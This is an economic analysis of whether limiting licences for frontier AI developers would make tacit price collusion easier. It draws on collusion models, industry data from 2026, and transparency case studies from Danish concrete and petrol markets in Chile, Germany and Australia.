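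Gilo and colleagues cite a study by Parker and Röller, which found that American mobile operators tended to collude more in one market if they ran a joint venture in another. A regulator choosing between two applicants for the last licence would therefore have some reason to prefer the one that shares fewer other businesses with the existing licensees.

### Shared chip and cloud suppliers

Licensees that rent computing from the same company may have similar costs, making it easier to settle on a common price. The supplier may also be a competitor. Corrigan (2025) warns in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that large technology companies can use their control over computing, data and distribution to pick winners among AI developers. In a collusive group, a supplier could use the same power to punish a developer that cut its prices. It could refuse that developer extra capacity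 without starting a price war that would hurt every other licensee.

Cloud companies may also learn of a price cut before other rivals do. Lichtenberg reports that customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. Google might therefore see a discount that Anthropic could hide from OpenAI, which would shorten the time it takes a rival to detect the cut.

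Such retaliation would put the supplier's own revenue at risk. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). Long contracts may also limit a supplier's freedom to retaliate. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Once a developer has to pay for computing anyway, serving another customer costs it little until that capacity is full. Anthropic's contracts with these two competitors could therefore give it a stronger reason to undercut them when it has spare capacity.

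## Barriers to entry, fast innovation and the state of competition in 2026

Companies outside a colluding group can undercut it, as can its own members. If four developers charge $10 per million tokens that cost $4 to serve, a fifth company could charge $8 and still make a good profit. Where anyone may enter the market, high prices attract competitors who bring them down. A cap on licences removes this check, because a company without a licence cannot sell.

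### What the threat of entry does to collusion

Newcomers weaken collusion even before they arrive. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm that expects entry to wipe out its future profits has less to lose from a price war, so it is more tempted to cheat. In their example, there is a probability μ in each period that a newcomer appears, sells at cost for that period and leaves again. With n established firms, collusion then holds only if

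δ ≥ (n − 1) / (n − μ).

To sustain collusion, four firms need a discount factor of 0.75 if entry is impossible, 0.80 if the chance of entry is one in four, and 0.86 if it is one in two. A one-in-four chance of entry therefore makes collusion as hard to sustain as a fifth licence would.

However, a period here is the time rivals need to respond to a price cut, and serious competitors in frontier AI appear far less often than that. xAI took 17 months from its founding to reach the top three, which Korinek and Vipra (2024) regard as rapid in *Concentrating Intelligence*. If rivals respond within a month and a newcomer arrives about once every two years, μ is roughly 0.04, and the threshold for four firms rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. Even if the newcomer stayed and ended the collusion for good, the threshold would rise only to 0.78. Free entry would thus do little to stop four developers from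 starting to collude. Its main benefit is that a newcomer eventually undercuts them, which a licence cap would prevent.

### Growth with and without new entrants

Growth makes collusion easier when the number of firms is fixed, as the calculation of detection lags showed, but European officials and judges have usually assumed that growth makes it harder. In the Airtours case, the Commission listed slow growth and high barriers to entry among the conditions that would help the tour operators collude, and the judges replied that the market was growing strongly and was easy to enter.

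Vasconcelos shows in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* how both views can be right. He models two established firms that choose quantities in a growing market, and a third that can enter by paying a one-off cost. If that cost is high enough to keep the third firm out, growth makes collusion easier. If it is moderate, the two firms may be unable to collude at all before the third arrives, even though all three could collude perfectly afterwards.

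The made-up market from the earlier sections shows why. Two colluding firms earn $800 each. Suppose a third is about to enter because it expects to share in the high price, which would leave each firm with $533. If one of the two cheats now, it earns $900 and starts a price war. The price war keeps the newcomer out for a while, since three competing firms would earn only $400 each. Until the newcomer enters, the two competing firms earn $711 each, more than the $533 they would have earned by continuing to collude. Because cheating is more profitable at first, firms that are not very patient cheat just before the third would enter. Each firm can foresee this, so collusion also breaks down in earlier periods.

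The strength of this effect depends on how long the price war delays entry. A newcomer that expects $400 instead of $533 waits until the market is a third larger. That takes three years in a market that grows by 10% a year, but only about three months in one that triples every year. AI is closer to the second case. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Few patient firms would break up a collusive arrangement for three months of better profits.

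Growth this fast would therefore mostly help AI developers collude, unless it also brought in new companies. A regulator that capped the number of licences would keep those companies out, while the growth would still make collusion easier.

### How many developers the market can support

The market may not have room for every company the government is willing to license. Each developer has to pay for training before it sells anything, and its profit from sales shrinks as more rivals enter.

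Suppose firms choose quantities and the price is a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity on sale, a is the price at which sales would stop, and b is how much each extra unit lowers the price. Each unit costs c to supply, and each firm also has a fixed cost F per period. If n equal firms compete without colluding, each supplies (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units and the price exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs, (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). Firms break even only if this is at least F, so the largest number that can survive is

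n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1, rounded down.

In the made-up market, a is $100, c is $20 and b is $1. With a fixed cost of $200, the formula gives 4.66, so four firms can survive. Each earns $256 before paying the fixed cost and keeps $56 after. If a fifth joined, each would earn $178 before the fixed cost and lose $22 overall.

A regulator could still issue six licences in this market. If the six firms competed, each would lose $69 per period and some would eventually close or seek a merger, whereas each would make a profit of $67 if they colluded. Perfect collusion could keep up to eight firms in business. Issuing more licences than the market can support therefore gives companies a strong reason to collude, and the survival of all six would not prove that competition was healthy.

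The table uses the same formula to estimate roughly how many AI developers could break even, depending on each developer's yearly fixed cost and on what a single seller could earn from the whole market before fixed costs. The amounts are illustrative.

| Yearly profit of a single seller before fixed costs | Fixed cost $25bn each | $50bn each | $100bn each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | 4 | 3 | 1 |
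| $400bn | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| $1,000bn | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some of that pays for serving customers and is not a fixed cost. Nobody knows what the market will be worth, so a regulator cannot use the table to decide how many licences to issue. The table does show that a larger market need not support more companies. If profits and training costs both double, the market supports the same number of companies, and OpenAI's revenue and computing bill both roughly tripled within a year. Developers choose how much to spend on training, and larger potential profits give them a reason to spend more.

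Fewer developers could survive if customers saw their models as interchangeable and every developer had spare capacity. Price competition would then push prices down to the cost of serving customers, and no developer could recover its training costs unless it were the only seller left. More could survive if their models suited different customers.

### Forecasts that few would survive

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve it more cheaply than several. They pointed to high training costs, the low cost of serving each additional customer, and scarce talent, data and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models when they wrote.

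A little over a year later, Korinek and Vipra found a very different market. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. The two economists still warned that economies of scale could concentrate the market later.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, also expect a few companies to dominate. They doubt that patents or secrecy will keep newcomers out for long, since rivals learn how to build good models. But newcomers lack other things they need, such as computing power, non-public data, and established safety procedures. Established companies can ration access to some of these.

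The market has so far not concentrated as early as forecast, but rising costs make the forecast more plausible. The largest developers are now planning data centres that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The break-even formula applies to companies that must cover their costs from their own sales. While investors cover the losses, the market can hold more developers than its sales can support, and a regulator that counted them in 2026 might license several that would later fail.

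### Why innovation makes collusion harder

The earlier calculation of detection lags included the risk of a breakthrough that drives the other firms out of the market. Smaller advances also make collusion harder to sustain, because they leave firms with unequal products.

Suppose two licensees each spend $4 to serve a million tokens, and customers will pay up to $10 for the follower's model and $12 for the leader's better one. While they collude, the leader earns $8 per million tokens and the follower $6. In a price war the follower would sell at $4, but the leader could charge just under $6, keep every customer and still earn almost $2. The leader therefore gains more from cheating than the follower and loses less in the price war that follows. If the two share customers equally, the leader needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep colluding, compared with 0.50 for equal firms. By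 Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, they could lower this to 0.57 by leaving the leader 57% of the customers.

That remedy assumes that the same company stays ahead. If the lead changed every few months, the two companies would have to keep moving customers back and forth without discussing it. A company that expected to lose its lead soon would also have a reason to win customers while it could.

### Leaders, prices and losses in late 2026

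The lead in AI capability has changed often. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index, which combines many capability tests, for about a year, but since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The count appears to include changes within one company, since OpenAI's o3-pro followed its own o3 in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models.

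So many changes of leader make it unlikely that the leading developers have been holding back better models for long. They are weaker evidence that the market is too unstable for collusion on price. In the theory, a breakthrough ends the rivals' business, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each lost the lead and stayed in business. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after another company overtook it. A company that can respond that quickly may have had an improvement in reserve, and rivals who expect such a response gain less from moving first.

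The number of competitors depends on which firms are counted. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, reports that the number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best available performance at some price rose from 2 to 8 over three years. Epoch AI names only five laboratories at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Musk's company, later named SpaceXAI. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, counts three major suppliers of models to businesses: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A bank that needs the most capable model therefore has far fewer sellers to choose from than a shop that needs a cheap chatbot.

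Prices for a given level of performance have fallen quickly. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell much faster, by a factor of five to ten a year. List prices for the newest models have not followed this trend. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that Google's have been tripling each year and that OpenAI's flagship has become more expensive again after an earlier fall. When Anthropic updated its Fable model in September, it kept the list price at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, but cut the charge for rereading stored text by 75%, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

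Epoch AI has interpreted falling prices as a sign of both stronger competition and greater efficiency. Efficiency alone could explain much of the fall, since even a monopolist charges less when its costs drop. If the unit cost in the made-up market fell from $20 to $2, four colluding firms would lower their price from $60 to $51, and four competing firms would lower theirs from $36 to about $22. A regulator would need to know costs as well as prices to separate the effects of competition and efficiency. *The Price of Progress* tries to isolate technical progress by studying models that anyone can download and run. Many companies can serve these models, so prices for them should stay close to cost.

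The available figures on costs are incomplete. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, estimates that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost about $2.7 billion. Training cost another $4.1 billion, and total spending came to $9.7 billion. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which also exceeds a year's revenue at its August rate. Losses on this scale suggest a race to build better models, but they do not rule out restraint on price. Companies could tacitly collude to keep their margins high and still spend more than they earn competing in research.

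High margins can also arise without collusion. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer whose data centres are full gains nothing by cutting its price, whatever its rivals would do. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that firms that together cannot serve the whole market can each charge the monopoly price without colluding. If capacity catches up with demand, margins will be a better test for collusion, because developers with idle chips would have a reason to cut prices and customers would be ready to move. Several large companies told Axios (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026) that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch.

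The evidence therefore suggests that developers compete strongly on capability, but it remains unclear how strongly they compete on price. The evidence also comes from a market with no cap on the number of developers. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leading producers in 2023. If a government had licensed only those three, xAI could not have caught up with them a year later, and the market might be far less competitive today.

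### Open-weight and foreign models as a competitive fringe

Licensees would also compete with sellers outside the group, known as a competitive fringe. In AI, this fringe is mainly open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and foreign companies' models. Epoch AI's capability scores from mid-2026 show that the two categories overlap heavily.

| Developer | Model | Score | Open weights? |
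|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | No |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | No |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | No |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | No |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | Yes |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | Yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | No |

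The margins of error are several points wide, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. Companies have since released stronger models. By late 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI held the top three places on another index, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

The fringe limits what a colluding group can charge. Suppose several cloud companies serve an open-weight model at its cost of $2 per million tokens, and customers think the licensees' model is worth $5 more. The licensees can charge no more than $7, even if they collude perfectly and customers would otherwise pay $10. If their own cost is $4, their margin falls from $6 to $3. But because the incentive condition does not depend on the price, the fringe reduces the harm from collusion without making collusion less likely.

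How much the open-weight fringe reduces the harm from collusion depends on how far it lags behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The gap was larger in computer security, at six to seven months in October according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier put it at four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports. A colluding group could therefore overcharge mainly for abilities its models had gained in the past few months, and the fringe offers no protection to customers who need those abilities. Besanson argues that models offered only to selected partners can earn high profits for longer because ordinary competition does not reach them.

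So far the fringe is commercially small. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A fringe can hold prices down without selling much, as long as customers could switch to it. But low revenue may mean that many customers do not consider these models good or trustworthy enough, in which case the licensees could ignore the fringe.

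A regulator also cannot count on companies to keep releasing open models. Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for a lively open ecosystem might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals, and they had Meta in mind. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without open weights. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that open weights shift concentration towards whoever has the most chips, because running the models still requires them. He has an interest in the question, but his point about chips is sound.

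Licensing could remove the fringe altogether. If the law required a licence for every model above a fixed level of capability, open models would soon reach that level. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and Z.ai's open GLM-5.1 scored 150.7 eight months later. A threshold set at GPT-5's level would by now cover several Chinese open-weight models. A government might want to exclude them on safety or security grounds, because users can remove their safeguards. But in the example above, excluding them would let a colluding group raise its price from $7 back to $10. A threshold that rose with the frontier would keep the fringe in place, but models with abilities that were recently the most dangerous would no longer need a licence.

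### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Critics have long accused the large AI companies of supporting safety rules to keep smaller rivals out. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that leading developers might lobby for regulation that suited them and come to dominate their regulators.

Amodei answered the charge in August 2026, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He called the choice between regulation that gives power to a chosen few and no regulation, with power spread widely, a false one. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. By his account, California's SB 53, which the company supported, exempts developers below $500 million. The testing Anthropic has proposed to the federal government would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones. In his view, AI tends to concentrate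 power anyway, because larger models gain so much from more computing, and fair institutions can restrain the companies that benefit.

The reply is convincing for small developers but less so for companies about to reach the frontier, since a company that spends billions of dollars training a leading model is too large for an exemption. For these companies, much depends on what the rules cost. In the made-up market, raising the fixed cost from $200 to $260 cuts the number of firms that can survive from four to three. But testing and paperwork would have to become extremely expensive to have that effect on companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing.

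A cap on licences would keep companies out even if small developers were exempt from licensing. A small developer could operate freely below the threshold, but once its models became good enough to threaten the licensees, it would need a licence, and the government would already have given them all out. Its chances of getting one would depend on how the government allocated licences and how often it reopened applications. Amodei's proposals contain no such cap, so his reply does not address this problem.

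## When transparency helps firms collude and when it hinders them

Where a cap on licences keeps newcomers out, only the colluding firms can undercut the high price, and each has to consider how soon the others would notice. The calculation of detection lags showed that halving the time before rivals respond nearly doubles the number of firms that can collude. Governments pass laws that make prices or sales public to help customers, and in some markets prices have fallen afterwards, although this reasoning implies that any such law would help firms collude.

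### Secret discounts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that colluding firms' main difficulty is policing each other. A firm that cuts its price openly gains little because its rivals match the cut, but if it cuts secretly it can take customers while the others still charge the high price. It will therefore offer secret discounts only to large customers, because each additional discount makes discovery more likely. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63% chance of hearing about at least one when the firm gives it to 100 customers, and are almost certain to when it gives it to 1,000. Stigler concluded that firms can often collude against small customers even when they cannot against large ones. AI developers would fit this pattern, since they publish what they charge individual subscribers but negotiate privately with a bank or a ministry.

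Rivals who never hear of a discount can still notice that they are losing customers. But some customers switch suppliers for other reasons, so a cheating firm can take a few without arousing suspicion. Stigler calculated how many it could take from each rival if firms tolerate ordinary random losses. In a market with 20 large customers, 95% of whom would normally stay with their supplier, his figures for each rival add up to an undetected sales gain of about 7% for a cheating firm with one rival, 34% with three and 46% with four. With 100 customers, the gains would be 3%, 13% and 17%. Extra licensees would therefore make secret discounts more tempting. The incentive condition leaves out this effect because it assumes that firms always detect cheating.

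A government can make collusion easier by publishing the bids it receives. Stigler called sealed bids, opened in public with each bidder's price, "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". If a government bought AI services in a few large contracts to make collusion harder, publishing every bid would undo part of the benefit.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Firms with poor information may still be able to collude, though less profitably. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, so a low price may mean that a rival has produced too much or that demand has fallen. The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed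 time and then go back to colluding.

No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it. They still start a price war when prices fall, because otherwise each firm would produce more and blame the low price on weak demand. Green and Porter concluded that repeated price wars do not prove that attempts at collusion have failed. If licensees' prices collapse every year or two, the firms could still be colluding successfully.

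Ivaldi and colleagues set out a simpler version with two firms that choose prices, and it extends easily to any number. Suppose that in any month there is a probability µ that no customer places an order. A licensee that sells nothing cannot tell why, so all the licensees sell at cost for the next T months. Let π be the group's profit in a normal month and V the value to one firm of continuing to collude. Cheating does not pay if

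δ(1 − δ^T)V ≥ π(1 − 1/n), where V = (1 − µ)(π/n) / (1 − (1 − µ)δ − µδ^(T+1)).

The left-hand side of the condition is the profit a cheating firm loses in a price war, and the right-hand side is the extra profit the firm gains by taking the whole market for a month. The table gives the results for four firms with a monthly discount factor of 0.95.

| Chance of a month without orders | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Share of months spent in price wars |
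|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 months | 20% |
| 10% | 6 months | 38% |
| 15% | 10 months | 60% |
| 20% | 31 months | 86% |

If the chance of bad luck is above 21%, even the threat of a permanent price war cannot sustain collusion. Extremely patient firms could tolerate a somewhat higher chance, but it must stay below 1/n, where n is the number of firms. That limit is one in four for four firms and one in two for two, so noisy information limits how many firms can collude.

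Better information makes the price wars rarer and shorter. Suppose the chance of a month without orders is 20%, and a published statistic lets the firms recognise half of these months as failures of demand. They then start price wars only after the other half. Because collusion is now worth more, the threat of an eight-month price war is enough to deter cheating, compared with 31 months without the statistic. The share of months spent in price wars falls from 86% to 44%. If the statistic let the firms recognise every failure of demand, they would never need a price war.

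Data on total industry sales would be enough for firms to tell a collapse in demand from cheating, since total sales collapse when demand does but not when one firm takes its rivals' customers. Ivaldi and colleagues note that data on individual firms help more because they show which firm cheated. They add that even detailed data may not help if they arrive after a long delay.

Frontier AI fits the original model poorly. Green and Porter assume a stable industry whose firms sell identical products and know one another's costs. They also thought it natural to assume that such a complicated arrangement would begin with an explicit agreement. If licensees had never discussed prices, poor information would be more likely to keep collusion from starting than to lead to an orderly series of price wars.

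### Why some cartels hide their sales from each other

Several cartels have avoided full transparency. Members of a European graphite cartel passed around a calculator, and each secretly entered its own sales, so they learned only the total. Members of other cartels gave their figures to a trusted intermediary that returned only totals. These cartels were already illegal, so they weren't hiding individual figures to comply with the law. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) suggests that they did so because information about rivals also helps a firm see when and where cheating would be most profitable.

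Suppose three licensees have divided their customers, so that one sells only to hospitals, one only to banks and one only to law firms. In any month, each sector is equally likely to yield a profit of $8 million or $2 million, an average of $5 million. A company that enters the other two sectors without knowing that month's profits expects to gain $10 million. The others then retaliate, and it loses its own $5 million in every later month. The division holds if the discount factor is at least 0.67. If all three had to publish their order books at the start of each month, a company could wait until both of the other sectors were yielding $8 million and gain $16 million. The minimum discount factor would rise to 0.76, so publication would make this kind of collusion harder.

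The result depends on strict conditions. Each company must be the cheapest supplier in its own sector, always notice when a rival enters it, and be able to set its best price without knowing anything about the other sectors. Everyone must also know everyone's costs. Under these conditions, extra information only helps a firm that cheats. If firms may fail to notice an intruder, information also helps them catch one, and Sugaya and Wolitzky find that an intermediate amount can then be best for the cartel. They mention another of their papers, in which full transparency is best for colluding firms that choose quantities and face a straight-line demand curve, as in the made-up market of the earlier sections.

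Evidence from inside a cartel supports the view that secrecy can help firms collude. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies bidders that rigged auctions in the Japanese town of Kumatori. The member chosen to win could do better by varying its bid at random and keeping it secret, because another member who tried to undercut it might still lose the auction. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), by Sugaya and Wolitzky, analyses an outside intermediary, such as a supplier of pricing software, that reveals demand or cost data selectively to maximise the group's profit. The intermediary's best policy withholds some of the data and leads to rigid prices, which sometimes exceed the monopoly price.

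In these cases, firms had divided a market or rigged bids, usually by explicit agreement. Licensees that all sell general-purpose models to the same customers are closer to the ordinary case, where firms can collude more easily if they see one another's prices.

### What buyers learn

Publishing prices also lets customers compare them, and the more customers do so, the more business a firm wins by undercutting its rivals. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, combines this effect with faster detection of price cuts in a model of two sellers. A fraction φ of customers know both prices, and the rest pick a seller without comparing.

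Suppose the two sellers are equally good overall but suit different customers, and that a customer with the strongest preference would pay t dollars extra for the seller that suits it better. If the sellers compete, each charges t/φ above cost. If they collude and would punish cheating with permanent competition, the highest margin they can sustain is

(t/φ) × (1 + 3δ)/(1 − δ),

as long as customers are willing to pay it and δ is no more than φ/(2 + φ), which is 0.23 when 60% of customers are informed. Above that limit, a cheating firm's best price cut would win every informed customer, and the formula no longer applies. More informed customers lower this margin, and faster detection raises it, because δ is higher when rivals respond sooner. The table uses a t of $3 and assumes that rivals are slow to discover a price cut, so that δ is low.

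| Who uses the published prices | Informed customers | Discount factor | Margin under collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 0.1 | $7.22 |
| Sellers only | 60% | 0.2 | $10.00 |
| Buyers only | 90% | 0.1 | $4.81 |
| Both | 90% | 0.2 | $6.67 |

The same law could thus raise the margin from $7.22 to $10.00 or lower it to $4.81, depending on who reads the figures. If the sellers were not colluding, informed customers would still lower the margin, from $5.00 to $3.33.

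Informed buyers do less to break up collusion when products are identical. The four licensees each earn $6 million a month. If only a fraction φ of customers compare prices, a licensee that undercuts the others gains $18 million × φ. In the price war that follows, every licensee still earns its usual profit on the customers who do not compare, so it loses only $6 million × φ a month. A larger φ raises the gain from cheating and the loss from the price war in the same proportion, so the critical discount factor stays at 0.75.

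### Danish concrete

The best-known case of transparency raising prices is Danish ready-mixed concrete. Suppliers had public price lists but gave confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that 18 named plants actually charged for two grades of concrete, expecting builders to shop around and prices to fall. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices instead rose by 15–20% within a year, when inflation was 1–2%.

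The change was clearest around Aarhus, the second-largest city, where four plants in the sample supplied nearly the whole market. The authority published the first figures in April 1994, and between April and July these plants' prices rose by 20–25%. Before publication, prices had differed from the average by up to 30%, but eventually the largest discounts disappeared and all prices were within about 2–4% of the average.

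Albaek and colleagues considered whether a building recovery could explain the price rise. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages hardly moved and the price of cement fell. The study's main weakness is that it lacks a comparison, because the authority refused to release its earlier prices and the economists had none from regions where it published nothing. Still, a recovery would not easily explain why prices jumped in one quarter and converged. The authority stopped publishing prices in 1996.

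The figures were about three months old when published, so transparency did not have to be immediate to help firms collude. Because concrete cannot be transported far, typically fewer than five plants could serve a given customer, which is about the number of AI licensees under discussion.

### Petrol prices in Chile and Germany

The evidence from petrol is better, because governments introduced similar rules in several countries and researchers had prices from before and after. In 2012 Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of a change. The government started with the region around Santiago in March and added the rest of the country in stages until July. This let Luco compare stations already on the website with stations that had yet to join, using data from six cities from 2010 to 2013.

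Margins rose by about 9% on average. They rose most in areas where few people looked up prices on a smartphone app, which tended to be poorer, and fell in some richer areas where people searched more. The two-seller model predicts this pattern. But the stations in Luco's data joined the website in only four waves, a month apart, so the comparison rests on few independent changes. The margins also include some distribution costs, which Luco had to adjust for.

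Germany got the opposite result from a similar rule. Since September 2013, its stations have had to report every price change immediately to a central database, which passes the data to apps and websites. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones, which faced no new rule at the time. They estimate that the German rule lowered petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by 1.8%. The effect shrank after the first five months but did not disappear. Montag puts the fall at four to six euro cents a litre for petrol and two to four for diesel, which is large relative to stations' margins of around ten cents at the time.

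German sellers had little to learn from the database because, before 2013, the large oil companies required their stations to collect local competitors' prices several times a day. Many drivers did not know these prices, but within a year 44 websites and apps were distributing the data. Prices fell more for petrol than for diesel because diesel drivers, who drive more, had already been paying closer attention. Prices fell further when local radio stations began reading out the cheapest ones. The final version of the study, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (2026), also finds that the policy worked better where there were more sellers. The German prices from before the rule came from app users' reports, which may not be representative, but official national averages gave similar results.

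Governments can also publish prices in a format that helps buyers more than sellers. In Italy, motorway signs listing nearby stations' prices lowered those prices by one euro cent a litre, or about 20% of the stations' margins, according to Chicago Booth's *How to drive down gas prices*. Martin (2020), in *Market Transparency and Consumer Search*, estimates that German drivers would do best if they saw only the cheapest 20% of prices, because stations would then compete to be on the list. But Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025), in *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, found that transparency rules had no notable effect on prices in France.

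### How petrol retailers in Perth learned to coordinate

Perth, Australia, is the most worrying case for a licensing authority, because its petrol retailers appear to have worked out a common pricing plan through published prices alone. Since January 2001, stations there have had to send the state government their next day's prices by 2 pm, then charge those prices for 24 hours from 6 am. The government publishes each day's prices and the next day's on a website called Fuelwatch. Retailers can therefore monitor one another perfectly, while only 10–15% of shoppers use the site on a given day.

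*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) examined 1.6 million petrol prices from 2001 to 2014. Petrol retailers in Perth raise their prices sharply at intervals of a week or more, then cut them a little each day. Until 2009 the increases came on different days of the week and the cuts varied in size. Then BP, the largest retailer with 22% of stations, began to lead the others towards a simple pattern in which prices jumped on Thursdays and fell by two cents a litre on each of the following days. BP tested price changes to see whether the others would follow. The transition took about three years.

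Perth's average margins rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of that increase was national, but relative to other Australian cities, Perth's margins still rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on the period used.

Four retailers ran about two-thirds of Perth's stations, and independents ran most of the rest. The case weakens the laboratory finding that four sellers who cannot talk will compete. But the retailers had dealt with one another every day for eight years before the pattern emerged, about 3,000 rounds, compared with 1,200 in the longest experiment. Transparency gave them a way to communicate, which one large company eventually learned to use, but the delay means that transparency alone did not cause the coordination. AI developers would find it harder to coordinate this way, because they change their prices less often and their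 models differ more than petrol does.

Melbourne's petrol retailers had a private equivalent of Fuelwatch. Six large chains bought access to a platform that showed them, but not drivers, one another's prices almost immediately. Margins in the market rose by about 30% between 2007 and 2013, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. The chains used their prices to negotiate who should raise prices first and how long the others could wait to follow. They took about five years and several price wars to reach a stable arrangement.

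The Australian competition authority sued the price-sharing platform in 2014, and the settlement removed one chain, Coles, from it. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that competition then weakened. They argue that because Coles could no longer follow its rivals' prices closely, it was in effect committed to its own, which allowed margins to rise. Regulators may therefore do better to close a price exchange to every seller than to exclude one.

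### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast between Denmark and Germany comes from what sellers already knew before publication. Publication showed Danish firms their rivals' secret discounts, while in Germany it mainly informed drivers.

Rules about when firms may change prices can also affect how easily they coordinate. In April 2026 Germany limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon, but let them cut prices at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) finds that petrol margins rose by five to six cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel margins. The study covers only two weeks on each side of the change, during an energy crisis, so the effect may not last. But a fixed hour for increases gives sellers an obvious time to raise prices together, much as Thursdays did in Perth.

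Large buyers of AI services already compare suppliers carefully, so publishing list prices would give them little new information. Publishing the terms of private contracts would be closer to the Danish case, because it would expose discounts that developers can now hide from one another.

### What companies tell their investors

Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2020) examined whether firms coordinate through what they disclose to investors. As other countries adopted leniency laws, which spare cartel members that confess, secret agreements became riskier for American companies that competed with firms from those countries. The American companies responded by publishing more about their customers, contracts and products in their financial reports, and they later earned higher profits.

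The result suggests that some companies move to legal, public channels when private communication becomes more dangerous. It is weaker evidence than the petrol studies because the economists could not see whether rivals read the reports or changed their prices in response, and more profitable companies may have other reasons to disclose more. A publicly listed frontier developer would have similar opportunities to tell rivals about its contracts and plans.

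### How competition authorities judge an exchange

Competition authorities judge whether an exchange of information is harmful by asking what rivals could do with it. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission treats recent figures as more dangerous than old ones, and figures for individual firms as more dangerous than totals or averages. It sets no fixed age at which data become harmless, because that depends on how often firms in the market renegotiate their prices. The Commission counts information as genuinely public only if customers and all competitors can obtain it equally easily and cheaply. Information on the Melbourne platform would not qualify, because only the sellers had access.

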